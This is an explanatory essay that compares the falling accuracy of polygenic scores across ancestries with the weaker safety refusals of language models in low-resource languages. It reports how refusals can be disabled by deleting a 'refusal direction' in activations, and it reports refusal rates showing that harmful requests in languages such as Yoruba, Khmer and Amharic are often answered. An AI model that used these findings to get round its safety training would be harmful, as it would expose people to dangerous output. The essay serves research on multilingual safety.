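# Population-skewed training data in genomics and its lessons for how AI safety behaviour generalizes across languages

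## Polygenic scores, safety training and their skewed data

A polygenic score predicts a trait or disease risk by adding up many small DNA effects. Researchers estimate those effects from a training cohort, a large group of people whose DNA and traits they have measured. Doctors are beginning to use such scores, and some breast cancer risk calculators now include one alongside family history.

Language models are the kind of AI system behind chatbots. During safety training, one stage of their development, they learn from examples or preference pairs to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

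Polygenic scores and safety training both depend on skewed data. Researchers built most polygenic scores from people of European ancestry, and the scores predict less well for people genetically distant from that group. Most safety data is in English, and many models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data. Geneticists have tracked the ancestry of their study participants since at least 2009 and have tried several ways to correct the skew, so their results may help developers decide which languages safety data should cover.

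### From an association study to a score

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, often by a single letter of DNA. Because chromosomes come in pairs, a person usually carries zero, one or two copies of a given version. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests each of millions of variants for a statistical link to a trait. For a trait such as height, researchers in effect fit a line for each variant, with height on one axis and the number of copies of one version on the other. The slope is the variant's estimated effect, which becomes its weight in the polygenic score. With so many tests, some links will appear by chance, so researchers usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ for a single variant.

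The score is then a weighted sum. Klinkhammer, Mayr and Maj (2026), in *An introduction to polygenic scores*, give the general form, in which *x* is the number of copies that person *i* carries of each variant and *β* is that variant's weight:

score of person *i* = *β*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *β*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ᵢₚ

In an invented example, three variants have weights of +0.30, −0.10 and +0.20 centimetres of height per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores (2 × 0.30) + (1 × −0.10) + (0 × 0.20) = 0.50 cm. Someone with none of the first, one of the second and two of the third scores 0 − 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.30 cm. Neither number means much alone, so users normally compare a person's score with the spread of scores in a reference population. Real scores can include far more variants. In *The Polygenic Score Catalog*, Lambert, Wingfield and colleagues (2024)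 demonstrate their software on a coronary artery disease score with 1,745,179 variants.

### Tag variants and causal variants

A variant can have a weight without affecting the trait. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together because the reshuffling of chromosomes between generations seldom separates them. The resulting correlation between nearby variants in a population is called linkage disequilibrium. If one variant affects height, the variants around it will also correlate with height. The variant that affects the trait is the causal variant, and a neighbour that only correlates with it is a tag variant.

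Within the training population, a tag predicts nearly as well as the causal variant. But the first variant in the sum above might be only a tag, and in a second population it might rarely occur with its causal neighbour. The formula would still add 0.60 cm for anyone there with two copies of the tag, although most of those people would have none of the effect.

Linkage disequilibrium differs between populations for historical reasons. The groups that left Africa some 50,000 to 100,000 years ago went through a severe drop in numbers, and their descendants have longer stretches of correlated variants than African populations do, as Navoly explains in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*. Shorter stretches make it easier to find which of several correlated variants is the causal one, a statistical task called fine-mapping.

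### Variance explained

For a trait such as height, researchers usually judge a polygenic score by *R*², the variance explained. This is commonly the squared correlation between the score and the measured trait in people whose data were not used to train the score. A correlation of 0.5 gives an *R*² of 0.25, so the score accounts for a quarter of the variation in the trait.

Even a perfect score of this kind could not reach an *R*² of 1, because diet, illness and rare variants also affect the trait. Klinkhammer and colleagues advise comparing *R*² with the trait's heritability from common variants, which sets an upper bound and is typically modest. They also point out that *R*² measures only association. A score that overestimates everyone's height by two centimetres has the same *R*² as one that is right on average, so a good *R*² does not guarantee that a patient's risk estimate is correct.

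To compare a score's accuracy across populations, researchers divide its *R*² in the target population by its *R*² in the training population. This ratio is the score's relative accuracy. If a score explains 20% of the variance in the training population and 10% in the target population, its relative accuracy is 0.5.

### What "ancestry" means here

Geneticists commonly sort people into groups with labels such as "European" or "East Asian". They usually do this with principal components, a small number of axes that summarise the main patterns of genetic difference in a sample. Each person gets the label of the reference group that their genome most resembles.

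Navoly calls the choice of reference groups and their boundaries "somewhat arbitrary". Ancestry inferred from DNA is continuous, with no clear line between groups, and nobody has a single ancestry in any meaningful sense. Ancestry is also different from race, which is a social classification. Racial groups can differ in disease for reasons unrelated to DNA, including cultural practices and the effects of racism, and comparisons that ignore these causes easily go wrong.

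In 2023 the US National Academies advised geneticists to describe people by their similarity to a named reference panel wherever possible. In response, Cerezo, Sollis and colleagues (2024), in *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog*, changed "ancestry category" to "ancestry label" in their public database of association studies. The label is meant as a search aid, not a biological class. The older vocabulary is still common in the literature, and "European ancestry" in the figures below means only that a study used that label.

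Genetic distance is how far a person's genome lies from the centre of the training cohort, usually measured as a straight line on the principal components. It does not depend on the labels, and two people with the same label can have quite different distances.

### How a language model gets its safety behaviour

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text in many languages, from which it learns to predict what comes next. High-resource languages such as English, Mandarin and Spanish have a great deal of text, while thousands of low-resource languages have little. Pretraining gives the model its command of languages, but does not by itself make it refuse a request for, say, bomb-making instructions.

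Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In its simplest form, developers show the model harmful requests with suitable refusals, and the model learns to imitate them. The other common form uses preference pairs. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built more than 4,000 such pairs in each of 12 European languages. Each pair contains two replies to the same harmful request, a "chosen" one that always refuses and a "rejected" one that complies. The team generated the rejected replies using a version of a Llama model with its refusals disabled. Training on the pairs makes the model more likely to give the chosen kind of reply and less likely to give the rejected kind.

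The usual measure of the result is the unsafe-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call it the attack success rate. A model that refuses everything scores zero, so a fair test also measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it reads a request. They average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones, which gives a direction in the space of activations. A harmfulness direction is one along which harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. Researchers use the same subtraction to find what Krasnodębska and colleagues describe as the refusal direction, and they can disable a model's refusals by deleting that direction.

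### The skew in genetics

The standard count of who appears in polygenic score research comes from *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations* (Duncan, Shen and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed 733 studies from the field's first decade, 2008 to 2017. Of these, 67% included only participants of European ancestry. Another 19% included only Asian participants, mostly in East Asian countries such as China and Japan. Studies of African, Hispanic or Indigenous peoples together made up 3.8%. People of European ancestry were represented at about 460% of their share of the world's population, and people of African ancestry at 17%.

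More recent figures count participants in association studies, which supply the weights for polygenic scores. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) reports that people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of these participants in mid-2025. The trend is unclear, since *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* (Corpas, Pius and colleagues, 2024) compiles figures that put the European share at 96% in 2009, about 81% in 2016, 86% in 2021 and 94.48% in September 2024.

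Part of that movement comes from the counting method. The public monitor behind the latest figures counts a person again for every study that uses their data, and in 2021 it showed 3,675.9 million participants in the United Kingdom, a country of 67 million. Corpas and colleagues warn that this may make diversity look worse than it is, since the absolute number of genomes from other groups is growing. The repeats still matter somewhat for polygenic scores, because each new analysis of the same volunteers produces another set of weights fitted to them.

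Many of the repeats come from the UK Biobank, a research collection of about half a million British volunteers. Around 30,000 of them belong to minority groups, and researchers often exclude these people because they worry about low statistical power. Cerezo and colleagues found that 71% of publications using the collection included only samples labelled European. So some of the skew arises after recruitment, when researchers choose which samples to analyse. The volunteers are also, on average, healthier, better educated and less deprived than the British population.

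The Polygenic Score Catalog held 4,735 scores in May 2024. Scores developed with non-European or mixed data were increasing steadily but still made up a small proportion, and most of the mixed samples were predominantly European. Testing has broadened faster, and Lambert and colleagues report that researchers now evaluate most of the catalogued scores in more than one ancestry group.

### The skew in safety research

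In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. They searched abstracts from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics for "safe" and "safety", then discarded 28% of the results as unrelated to the subject. Their yearly counts for the rest add up to 169 English-only papers and 49 that cover any other language. The gap between the two groups grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English. About half of the English-only papers don't name the language studied.

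Counting datasets gives almost the same proportion. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) lists 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The remaining 16 combine English with other languages. One of them covers 106 languages, but only through machine translation from English.

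The dataset count is weaker evidence about training than it may seem, because 112 of the 144 datasets exist for testing models and only 6 consist of good example conversations written for training. The datasets are also unusual in ways other than language. Nearly half are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few record people using a chatbot naturally.

Companies mostly keep their training data private, but their published reports give some indication of what it contains. Yong and colleagues examined 24 models that ranked high on a public leaderboard and whose developers had released such a report. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output). The other developers may have done such work without mentioning it. *LLM360 K2*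 (2025) gives a more detailed account of K2, an openly documented model with 65 billion parameters. It lists public datasets that the developers added to the model's safety training and describes several of them as English, including HarmfulQA, a collection of 1,960 prompts.

### Setting the two side by side

In this comparison, the safety data corresponds to the training cohort, and linguistic distance to genetic distance. Linguistic distance is how much two languages differ in grammar, script and vocabulary, or in a model's internal representations. It is not the same as scarcity of text. Frisian is closely related to English but has few speakers and little text, while Mandarin is distant from English but has plenty of text.

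The other two pairs are more speculative. A surface cue is a feature of a request, such as a particular English word or a familiar phrasing, that goes along with harm in the training data but isn't what makes the request harmful. A model that learned to refuse on such cues would resemble a score built on tag variants, and could fail when the same request arrived in Zulu. A model that relied on a concept of harm, independent of the wording, would resemble a score built on causal variants. The table's analogy still has to be tested because, although causal variants certainly exist at definite places on the chromosomes, experiments have to establish whether a language model has one concept of harm that serves all its languages.

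| Polygenic scores | Safety training | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Training cohort | Safety data | What the system learns from |
| Genetic distance | Linguistic distance | How far a new case lies from that data |
| Tag variant | Surface cue | A signal that helps only while it accompanies the cause |
| Causal variant | Concept of harm | The cause itself |

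## How the accuracy of polygenic scores falls with genetic distance

Breeders also predict traits from DNA. They must eventually retrain their models, because each generation is less closely related to the individuals in the training data. Scutari, Mackay and Balding (2015), in *Using Genetic Distance to Infer the Accuracy of Genomic Prediction*, suggested a way to judge when. They trained a model on one subset of a population, tested it on another, and repeated this for pairs of subsets at different genetic distances. Then they plotted the correlation between predicted and measured traits against distance, and called the result a "decay curve". They also warned that the usual test, which holds back a random part of the training sample, can overstate accuracy because the held-back individuals come from the same population.

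Several teams have since plotted such curves for people. They agree that, for most traits, accuracy falls on average with genetic distance from the training cohort, but they disagree about how well a person's distance predicts the score's accuracy for that person.

### Comparing groups inside one biobank

Many early comparisons used cohorts from different countries. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues, 2020) cites a height score trained in the UK Biobank that explained about 11% of the variance among British participants and 3% among participants in BioBank Japan, a relative accuracy of about 0.27. But the two groups also live in different places, and the biobanks collected their data separately. Either difference could lower the score's accuracy in Japan, even if genetic distance had no effect.

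Privé and colleagues (2022), in *Portability of 245 polygenic scores when derived from the UK Biobank*, removed some of these differences by training and testing scores within a single biobank. All participants lived in the United Kingdom when they joined, and the same project measured their traits and read their DNA. Privé and colleagues trained scores for 245 traits on people of north-western European ancestry and tested them in nine groups. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, reused these groups, which they call white British, Polish, Italian, Ashkenazi, Iranian, Indian, Chinese, Caribbean and Nigerian. Most groups are based on participants' countries of origin, and about 9% of participants were too genetically distant from every group to be assigned to one.

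Privé and colleagues found that accuracy already dropped within Europe and fell worldwide in proportion to genetic distance. In *Significant sparse polygenic risk scores across 813 traits in UK Biobank*, Tanigawa, Qian and colleagues (2022) used the same biobank to compare accuracy in each group with accuracy among white British participants, trait by trait, for quantitative traits such as height. The slope of that relationship, which is roughly the average relative accuracy across traits, was 0.91 for other white participants, 0.56 for South Asian, 0.47 for East Asian and 0.13 for African participants.

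The East Asian figure is well above the 0.27 for height in Japan. The comparison is loose, because the first figure averages many traits and the second covers only height, but it fits the suspicion that cross-country studies mix other losses of accuracy with the loss from genetic distance. Using a single biobank doesn't remove every other difference, since participants born in Nigeria and in Britain may have had very different childhoods even if the same laboratory processed their blood.

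### Distance for each person

An average accuracy for a group hides the differences among its members and leaves out anyone without a group label. Ding and colleagues therefore calculated genetic distance and accuracy for each person. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British participants in the UK Biobank, then applied them to 48,586 other participants and to 36,778 patients in ATLAS, a biobank in Los Angeles.

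They measured genetic distance on 20 principal components computed from the training cohort. The cohort's centre sits at zero on every axis, so the formula is

distance of person *i* = √(PC₁² + PC₂² + … + PC₂₀²)

Accuracy for one person is harder to define, because a correlation needs many people. Ding and colleagues used the uncertainty in the weights. Their training method produces at least 500 sets of weights, all plausible given the data, and each set gives the person a slightly different score. If those scores nearly agree, the data pin down the person's genetic value, meaning the sum they would get if the true effects were known. The formula is

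accuracy of person *i* = 1 − (variance of person *i*'s plausible scores ÷ variance of genetic values)

In an invented example where genetic values have a variance of 0.50, accuracy is 0.80 for a person whose plausible scores have a variance of 0.10, and 0.40 for a person whose plausible scores have a variance of 0.30. These accuracies are higher than the usual *R*² because they cover only the genetic part of the trait.

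In ATLAS, the correlation between genetic distance and this accuracy averaged −0.95 across the 84 traits. Accuracy also fell within groups that researchers usually treat as uniform. Among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the tenth of people furthest from the training cohort than for the nearest tenth. For height, average accuracy was the same (0.71) for the nearest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients and the furthest tenth of European-ancestry patients, although their ancestry labels would have suggested different accuracies.

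### How much of the correlation is built in

Part of the −0.95 correlation between genetic distance and accuracy follows from how Ding and colleagues calculate accuracy. In a simplified case where every variant has a small effect, they show that a person's loss of accuracy is proportional to their squared genetic distance from the training cohort, scaled by how much the cohort varies along each axis, divided by a sum computed from their DNA. In the UK Biobank, that ratio correlates almost perfectly with plain distance. The model would therefore almost inevitably produce a strong negative correlation for a trait with very many small effects.

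The calculation also assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone. It leaves out causal variants that exist in only some populations and effects that depend on the environment, so Ding and colleagues call their accuracy estimates an upper bound. In their example, one variant strongly affects counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among people of African ancestry, but it is so rare in the white British cohort that the training data exclude it. The model therefore overestimates the score's accuracy for African American patients.

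Ding and colleagues also checked the score against measured height, which doesn't depend on these assumptions. They divided the ATLAS patients into 20 bins by genetic distance and correlated the score with height in each bin. Accuracy still fell as distance rose, with a correlation of −0.92 between distance and accuracy across the bins. So the decline is real for height, though the −0.95 is not an independent measurement of it.

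*Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (Saunders, Vrieze and Liu, 2026) reports a larger test, based on self-reported smoking and drinking among 217,812 participants in All of Us, an American research programme. The participants were again divided into 20 bins by genetic distance. For the score that predicts whether a person has ever smoked regularly, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 when the weights came from 2.67 million people of European ancestry. For four other traits, including cigarettes per day and drinks per week, it ranged from −0.77 to −0.94.

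Accuracy also fell more steeply within European ancestry than Ding and colleagues had estimated. The smoking score explained 12.7% of the variance in the nearest tenth and 8.7% in the furthest, a loss of almost a third. The traits and methods differ, so the two estimates needn't match, but an upper bound on accuracy could easily understate the loss.

The table compares the group results of Saunders and colleagues with those from the UK Biobank. All the scores come from European-ancestry data. "American" refers to people who genetically resemble reference samples from Latin America, and a dash marks a group with no figure.

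| Group tested | Quantitative traits (Tanigawa and colleagues) | Smoking and drinking (Saunders and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Other white participants | 0.91 | – |
| South Asian | 0.56 | – |
| American | – | 0.36 |
| East Asian | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| African | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Saunders and colleagues suggest that culture and environment may make scores for behaviour transfer less well between ancestry groups. Their method may also slightly widen the gap in accuracy between groups, because they built 12 versions of each score and kept the one that performed best in the matching ancestry group, using the same participants for this choice as for the comparison.

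### Scores trained on other groups

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores trained on Europeans. When Saunders and colleagues used weights for the smoking trait from African-ancestry data, and measured distance from that cohort instead, the correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.33. This is likely because the African-ancestry cohort had 119,589 people, less than a twentieth of the European one, which made its weights much noisier and the scores poor predictors even in that population, so their accuracy had little room to fall with distance.

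Ding and colleagues avoided the problem of weak scores by simulating a trait that depends very heavily on DNA. They trained a score on 5,000 people from the Nigerian and Caribbean groups, and its accuracy again fell with genetic distance. This supports the idea that accuracy generally declines with distance, at least where genetic effects are the same in everyone, as they were in the simulation.

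Real data from Africa offer at most weak evidence that accuracy falls with genetic distance. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* compares seven scores in one African cohort. The score trained on southern African data, which were genetically closest to the cohort, did best but explained only 0.11% of the variance. Its p-value was 0.037, which is weak evidence for the best of seven scores.

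### Why distance says little about one person's error

In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used people's actual traits to test whether genetic distance nearly determines how well a score predicts a person's height, as a correlation of −0.95 might suggest. They trained scores for 15 traits on 336,923 white British participants in the UK Biobank and tested them on 69,500 others. They measured genetic distance using 40 principal components and scaled it so that the training cohort averages 1. On that scale, Han Chinese people from Beijing average about 102 and Yoruba people from Nigeria about 193.

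They measured accuracy for both groups and individuals. For groups, they sorted people by genetic distance into 250 bins of 278 people and calculated how much of the trait's variance the score explained in each bin, beyond age, sex and similar factors. For individuals, they squared the difference between each person's predicted and actual trait values.

The group-level accuracy of polygenic scores for height fell almost steadily with genetic distance, as earlier studies had found. But even when Wang and colleagues fitted a flexible curve, distance explained only 0.51% of the variance in individuals' squared prediction errors.

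Both results can hold at once. Suppose a trait has a variance of 1 and prediction errors follow a normal distribution. The score explains 20% of the variance in one half of a sample and 5% in the other, so the errors have variances of 0.80 and 0.95. Accuracy in the second half relative to the first is 0.25, which is a severe loss.

The average squared error is 0.80 in one half and 0.95 in the other. Each lies 0.075 from the overall mean of 0.875, so the variance between the halves is 0.075², or about 0.0056. The variance within each half is far larger. Most people have small errors and a few have very large ones, and squaring stretches the difference. For normal errors, the variance of the squares is twice the square of the error variance:

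- first half: 2 × 0.80² = 1.28
- second half: 2 × 0.95² ≈ 1.81
- average: about 1.54

Which half a person belongs to therefore explains about 0.4% of the variance in squared errors (0.0056 ÷ (1.54 + 0.0056)). Even if the score were useless in the second half, the figure would rise only to about 0.6%.

A steep fall in group accuracy would therefore give a figure of about 0.51% when measured person by person. Ding and colleagues calculated the expected uncertainty for someone at a given genetic distance, whereas Wang and colleagues measured actual errors, which also depend on diet, illness, chance and everything else the score leaves out. A prediction can therefore be excellent for someone far from the training cohort or terrible for someone near its centre.

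### Deprivation

The small percentage for genetic distance is less surprising than the fact that neighbourhood deprivation explained more for most traits. Wang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the Townsend index, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, and it explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variance in squared errors, depending on the trait. Average error rose steadily with deprivation for 11 of the 15 traits. The same arithmetic limits both percentages, so comparing them is still informative.

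It has two weaknesses. More than half of the test sample had a genetic distance of 10 or less, so the effect of distance was harder to detect than it would be in a sample spread evenly across the range. Squared error also depends on how much a trait varies, as well as on how well the score works. If body weight varies more in poorer neighbourhoods, errors there will be larger even if the score captures the genetic part equally well. The result therefore shows that predictions are further off for deprived people, but not that the score's weights are wrong for them.

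### Traits that break the pattern

Height is the usual example in this literature, but its prediction accuracy declines unusually steadily with genetic distance. In Wang and colleagues' data, individual accuracy for weight and body fat percentage peaked at intermediate distances. For white blood cell traits, group accuracy dropped close to zero at a short genetic distance from the training cohort.

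To see why, the team re-estimated the variants' effects in the nearer part of the test sample. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, 31.7% of the variants in the score changed sign, so a version that had appeared to raise the count now appeared to lower it. Some sign changes were inevitable, because the second sample was much smaller and its estimates noisier. But for triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability, only 9.6% of the variants changed sign. Wang and colleagues suspect that natural selection has changed immune genes unusually fast as populations were exposed to different diseases.

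Genome-wide distance predicts accuracy less well for other traits that depend heavily on a few variants. Of the 84 traits that Ding and colleagues studied, lipoprotein A, another substance in the blood, had the fewest contributing variants and the weakest correlation between distance and accuracy (−0.71). *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* reports a large gap between European and South Asian accuracy for height, which depends on very many variants, but almost none for HDL cholesterol, which depends on fewer.

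A single variant can also make a score trained on a smaller cohort more accurate than one trained on a larger cohort. Saunders and colleagues found that, among East Asian participants, a score for weekly drinks trained on East Asian data greatly outperformed every other drinking score, although the European cohort was about 15 times larger. The main reason was a variant in *ALDH2*, a gene involved in breaking down alcohol. The variant is common in East Asia and extremely rare elsewhere, so researchers could learn little about it from a European cohort of any realistic size.

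### Different measures, different trends

For some traits, whether accuracy rises or falls with genetic distance depends on how it is measured. Far from the training cohort, the score for white blood cell count explained almost none of the variance, yet its predictions for individuals became more accurate. This can happen if the trait varies less among distant people. Suppose a score explains 10% of a variance of 1 near the training cohort and none of a variance of 0.7 far from it. The average squared error falls from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the score no longer helps predict the trait.

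For diseases, doctors may care more about precision and recall. Precision is the share of people flagged as high-risk who have the disease, and recall is the share of people with the disease who are flagged. High precision matters most when treatment is risky, and high recall matters most when treatment is safe and cheap. Wang and colleagues flagged anyone whose type 2 diabetes score would fall in the top quarter of the training cohort. Precision stayed roughly constant at medium and large genetic distances, while recall generally rose. For asthma, precision and recall moved together.

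With a fixed threshold, recall can rise without any improvement in the score. In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 people genetically close to the training cohort have diabetes. The score flags 250 people, including 30 of the 80, so precision is 12% and recall is 37.5%. In a genetically distant group of 1,000, 120 have diabetes, and scores run higher for reasons unrelated to the disease, so 500 people cross the threshold. If the score carries no information in this group, it will flag about half of the 120, which leaves precision at about 12% and raises recall to about 50%.

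Ding and colleagues found that the average score changed with genetic distance for 82 of their 84 traits. For 30 of them, it moved in the opposite direction from the trait itself.

### Differences within one ancestry

Accuracy can vary just as much among people with nearly the same ancestry. Mostafavi and colleagues divided 337,536 white British participants in the UK Biobank by sex, age or deprivation. In each case they trained a score on a mixture of all the subgroups and tested it on new people from each one.

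A polygenic score for diastolic blood pressure was 1.15 times as accurate for women as for men. For body mass index, the score was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. For years of schooling, it was twice as accurate in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived. This twofold difference is about as large as the average gap in accuracy between European and East Asian participants in the same biobank.

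The schooling result is also the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found, which was that errors mostly grew with deprivation. The traits and measures differ, and schooling is awkward to study this way because it affects how deprived people are as adults. Dividing the sample by deprivation therefore also restricts the range of schooling within each quarter.

When Mostafavi and colleagues re-estimated the variants' effects in each subgroup, the effects tended to be larger where the score was more accurate. If genetic variance were the same in every subgroup and only environmental variance differed, a trait's total variance would be highest where DNA explained the smallest share of it. The three traits did not show this pattern.

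Later work suggests that the sex differences are common. *Widespread and Biologically Driven Sex Disparities in Polygenic Risk Prediction* tests published scores in the UK Biobank and reports that 41.2% of 1,295 disease scores and 73.2% of 1,968 scores for quantitative traits performed differently in men and women. Many of those scores predict the same traits, so it is fairer to count by trait. Performance differed between the sexes for 15 of 64 diseases and 43 of 81 quantitative traits.

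Family circumstances can also contribute to a score's accuracy. Parents whose DNA favours long schooling may pass on those variants and also provide a home full of books, and an ordinary association study includes the effect of the home in its estimates for the variants. Comparing siblings removes much of this family effect because they share parents. Mostafavi and colleagues estimated weights for the same variants in both ways, with samples chosen to give equal precision. The two kinds of score did about equally well for hair colour, body mass index and blood pressure, but the sibling-based score was substantially less accurate for years of schooling, household income, smoking and height. Height probably shows this gap partly because tall people tend to have children with other tall people. Home life and the choice of partner can differ between cultures, so accuracy that depends on them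 may not carry over to a new population, even a genetically close one.

Researchers who check whether a score is equally accurate across groups can test only the groupings they think of, such as age or sex. *Beyond predictive R2* describes a way to look for uneven accuracy without choosing a grouping first. It compares how strongly a score predicts a trait among people with low, medium and high values of that trait. For 22 of 25 traits in the UK Biobank, the strength at some point in the range differed from the overall estimate by a factor of at least 1.2. Researchers can use the method to find scores that need a closer look, but it does not identify the cause of the unevenness.

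## How safety behaviour varies from language to language

The nearest equivalent in safety training to a polygenic score's accuracy is how often a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Researchers can measure this in any language they can translate a test into, and several teams did so in 2025 and 2026. Most grouped languages by how much text exists in each and compared the groups, rather than plotting the results against linguistic distance.

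### Refusal in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three fairly small models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, the seven medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and the six low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

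On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Dividing the low-resource rate by the high-resource rate, as geneticists do for relative accuracy, gives 0.50. The ratio varies widely by model, at 0.74 for Gemma, 0.39 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen.

In most languages, the models still refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, which they refused about 1% of the time in high-resource languages and 10% in low-resource ones. Qwen was an exception in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, and in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% and 5.4%. In both languages, its refusals barely depended on whether a request was harmful.

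The absolute figures are a little uncertain because another model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which replies counted as refusals. When people checked 600 of its decisions on low-resource replies, they agreed with 92.5%. Most of the errors were replies it had wrongly counted as refusals, so the true low-resource refusal rates may be slightly lower. Aziz and colleagues also relied on existing machine translations and on Google Translate for the languages they added. They translated the requests back into English and scored their similarity to the originals out of 100. The harmful requests scored 88 to 94 in low-resource languages and 93 to 96 in high-resource ones. That difference seems too small to explain a halving of refusals, although translating back can't show whether a request sounds natural to a Khmer speaker.

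### Distance from English or scarcity of text

The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, with languages grouped by their amount of web text. Most of the low-resource languages in this sample are also very unlike English, so the averages can't separate the effect of scarce text from that of distance from English. A few individual languages help separate the two. English belongs to the Indo-European family, which also includes most European languages and many in Iran and South Asia.

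| Language | Web text | Indo-European? | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | Yes | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Chinese | High | No | 81.3% | 92.1% | 82.0% |
| Japanese | High | No | 80.8% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
| Arabic | Medium | No | 82.5% | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| Hindi | Medium | Yes | 66.3% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Sinhala | Low | Yes | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
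| Khmer | Low | No | 31.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |

Chinese is unrelated to English and uses a different script, yet the models refuse harmful requests in Chinese at close to the rate in European languages. Sinhala, spoken in Sri Lanka, is a distant relative of English, but its average refusal rate over the three models is no higher than that of Khmer, which is unrelated. Among medium-resource languages, those related to English also show little or no advantage. Qwen refused an average of 70% of harmful requests in the Indo-European languages (Greek, Hindi and Persian) and 78% in the others (Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai). For Gemma and Llama, the two groups differ by about a percentage point or less.

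Nigerian Pidgin is a useful test because it takes most of its vocabulary from English but has little written text. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares six models in English, Yoruba and Pidgin, and reports that most of them refused substantially more often in English than in either of the others, so Pidgin's closeness to English did not keep these models from refusing less in it.

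Refusal rates also depend on the test. In the Pidgin study, Llama-3.1-8B refused no harmful requests in Yoruba, while Aziz and colleagues measured a 20.8% refusal rate for the same model in that language. The two studies used different requests, and in the Pidgin study people checked each refusal by hand.

These comparisons suggest that scarce text matters more than distance from English, but distance may still have some effect. Among the ten high-resource languages, English had the highest refusal rate in all three models and Japanese the lowest. A language can also have plenty of text but little safety data. Chinese has more of both than most languages, so its good results could come from either.

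### Measuring linguistic distance

Geneticists can measure a person's distance from a training cohort, but AI researchers can't measure a language's distance from developers' safety data without access to that data. They usually measure the language's distance from English instead, and there are several ways to do this.

One way to measure how similar two languages are is to compare their typological features, or structural properties such as word order. The URIEL database uses these features to calculate a syntactic distance between languages, and also provides distances based on the language family tree, geography and speech sounds. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests how well these distances track similarity inside models. It compares the internal representations of models that each learned a single language, across 36 pairs of languages. Syntactic distance had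 the strongest correlation with similarity (−0.60), followed by family-tree distance (−0.45) and geographic distance (−0.39). Distance in speech sounds had no clear relationship with similarity.

Those correlations don't identify a cause, because the four distances correlate with each other. Neighbouring languages are often related, and related languages often have similar grammar. Similarity was also weaker between models that had learned their languages less well. A pair of languages can therefore look distant inside a model because the model was trained on too little text in one of them.

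Distance measures are weaker predictors of how well learning carries over from one language to another. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026), the best simple measure was the overlap in short sequences of characters, which depends heavily on script. Its correlation with transfer was only 0.225. Overlap in tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text, did about as well (0.222), and a combination of six URIEL distances did no better than chance. A statistical model that used the full list of typological features explained 49% of the variance, eleven times as much as the best simple measure. Differences between languages therefore matter for transfer, but a single distance discards most of the useful information. The study did not test safety behaviour, which may depend on other features.

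| Measure | What it captures | What it also reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Typological features | Differences in structure | Shared ancestry and geography |
| Script and token overlap | Shared written forms | Borrowed words, and how finely the model splits each script |
| Share of web text | Roughly how much text was available for pretraining | The amount of safety data, which tends to be larger for the same languages |
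| Similarity inside the model | How alike the model's processing is | How well the model learned each language |

A language's share of web text is the easiest measure to use, but it is only a proxy for the language's share of a particular model's training data, because developers may filter or reweight web pages.

### Weak evidence for a decline with distance

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Lost in Translation?* (2026) that safety declines as languages get further from English. They compared results for five Indian languages with results for French, German and Spanish. The models refused between 80.7% and 86.3% of harmful requests in the European languages, but only 21.4% to 43.8% in the Indian ones.

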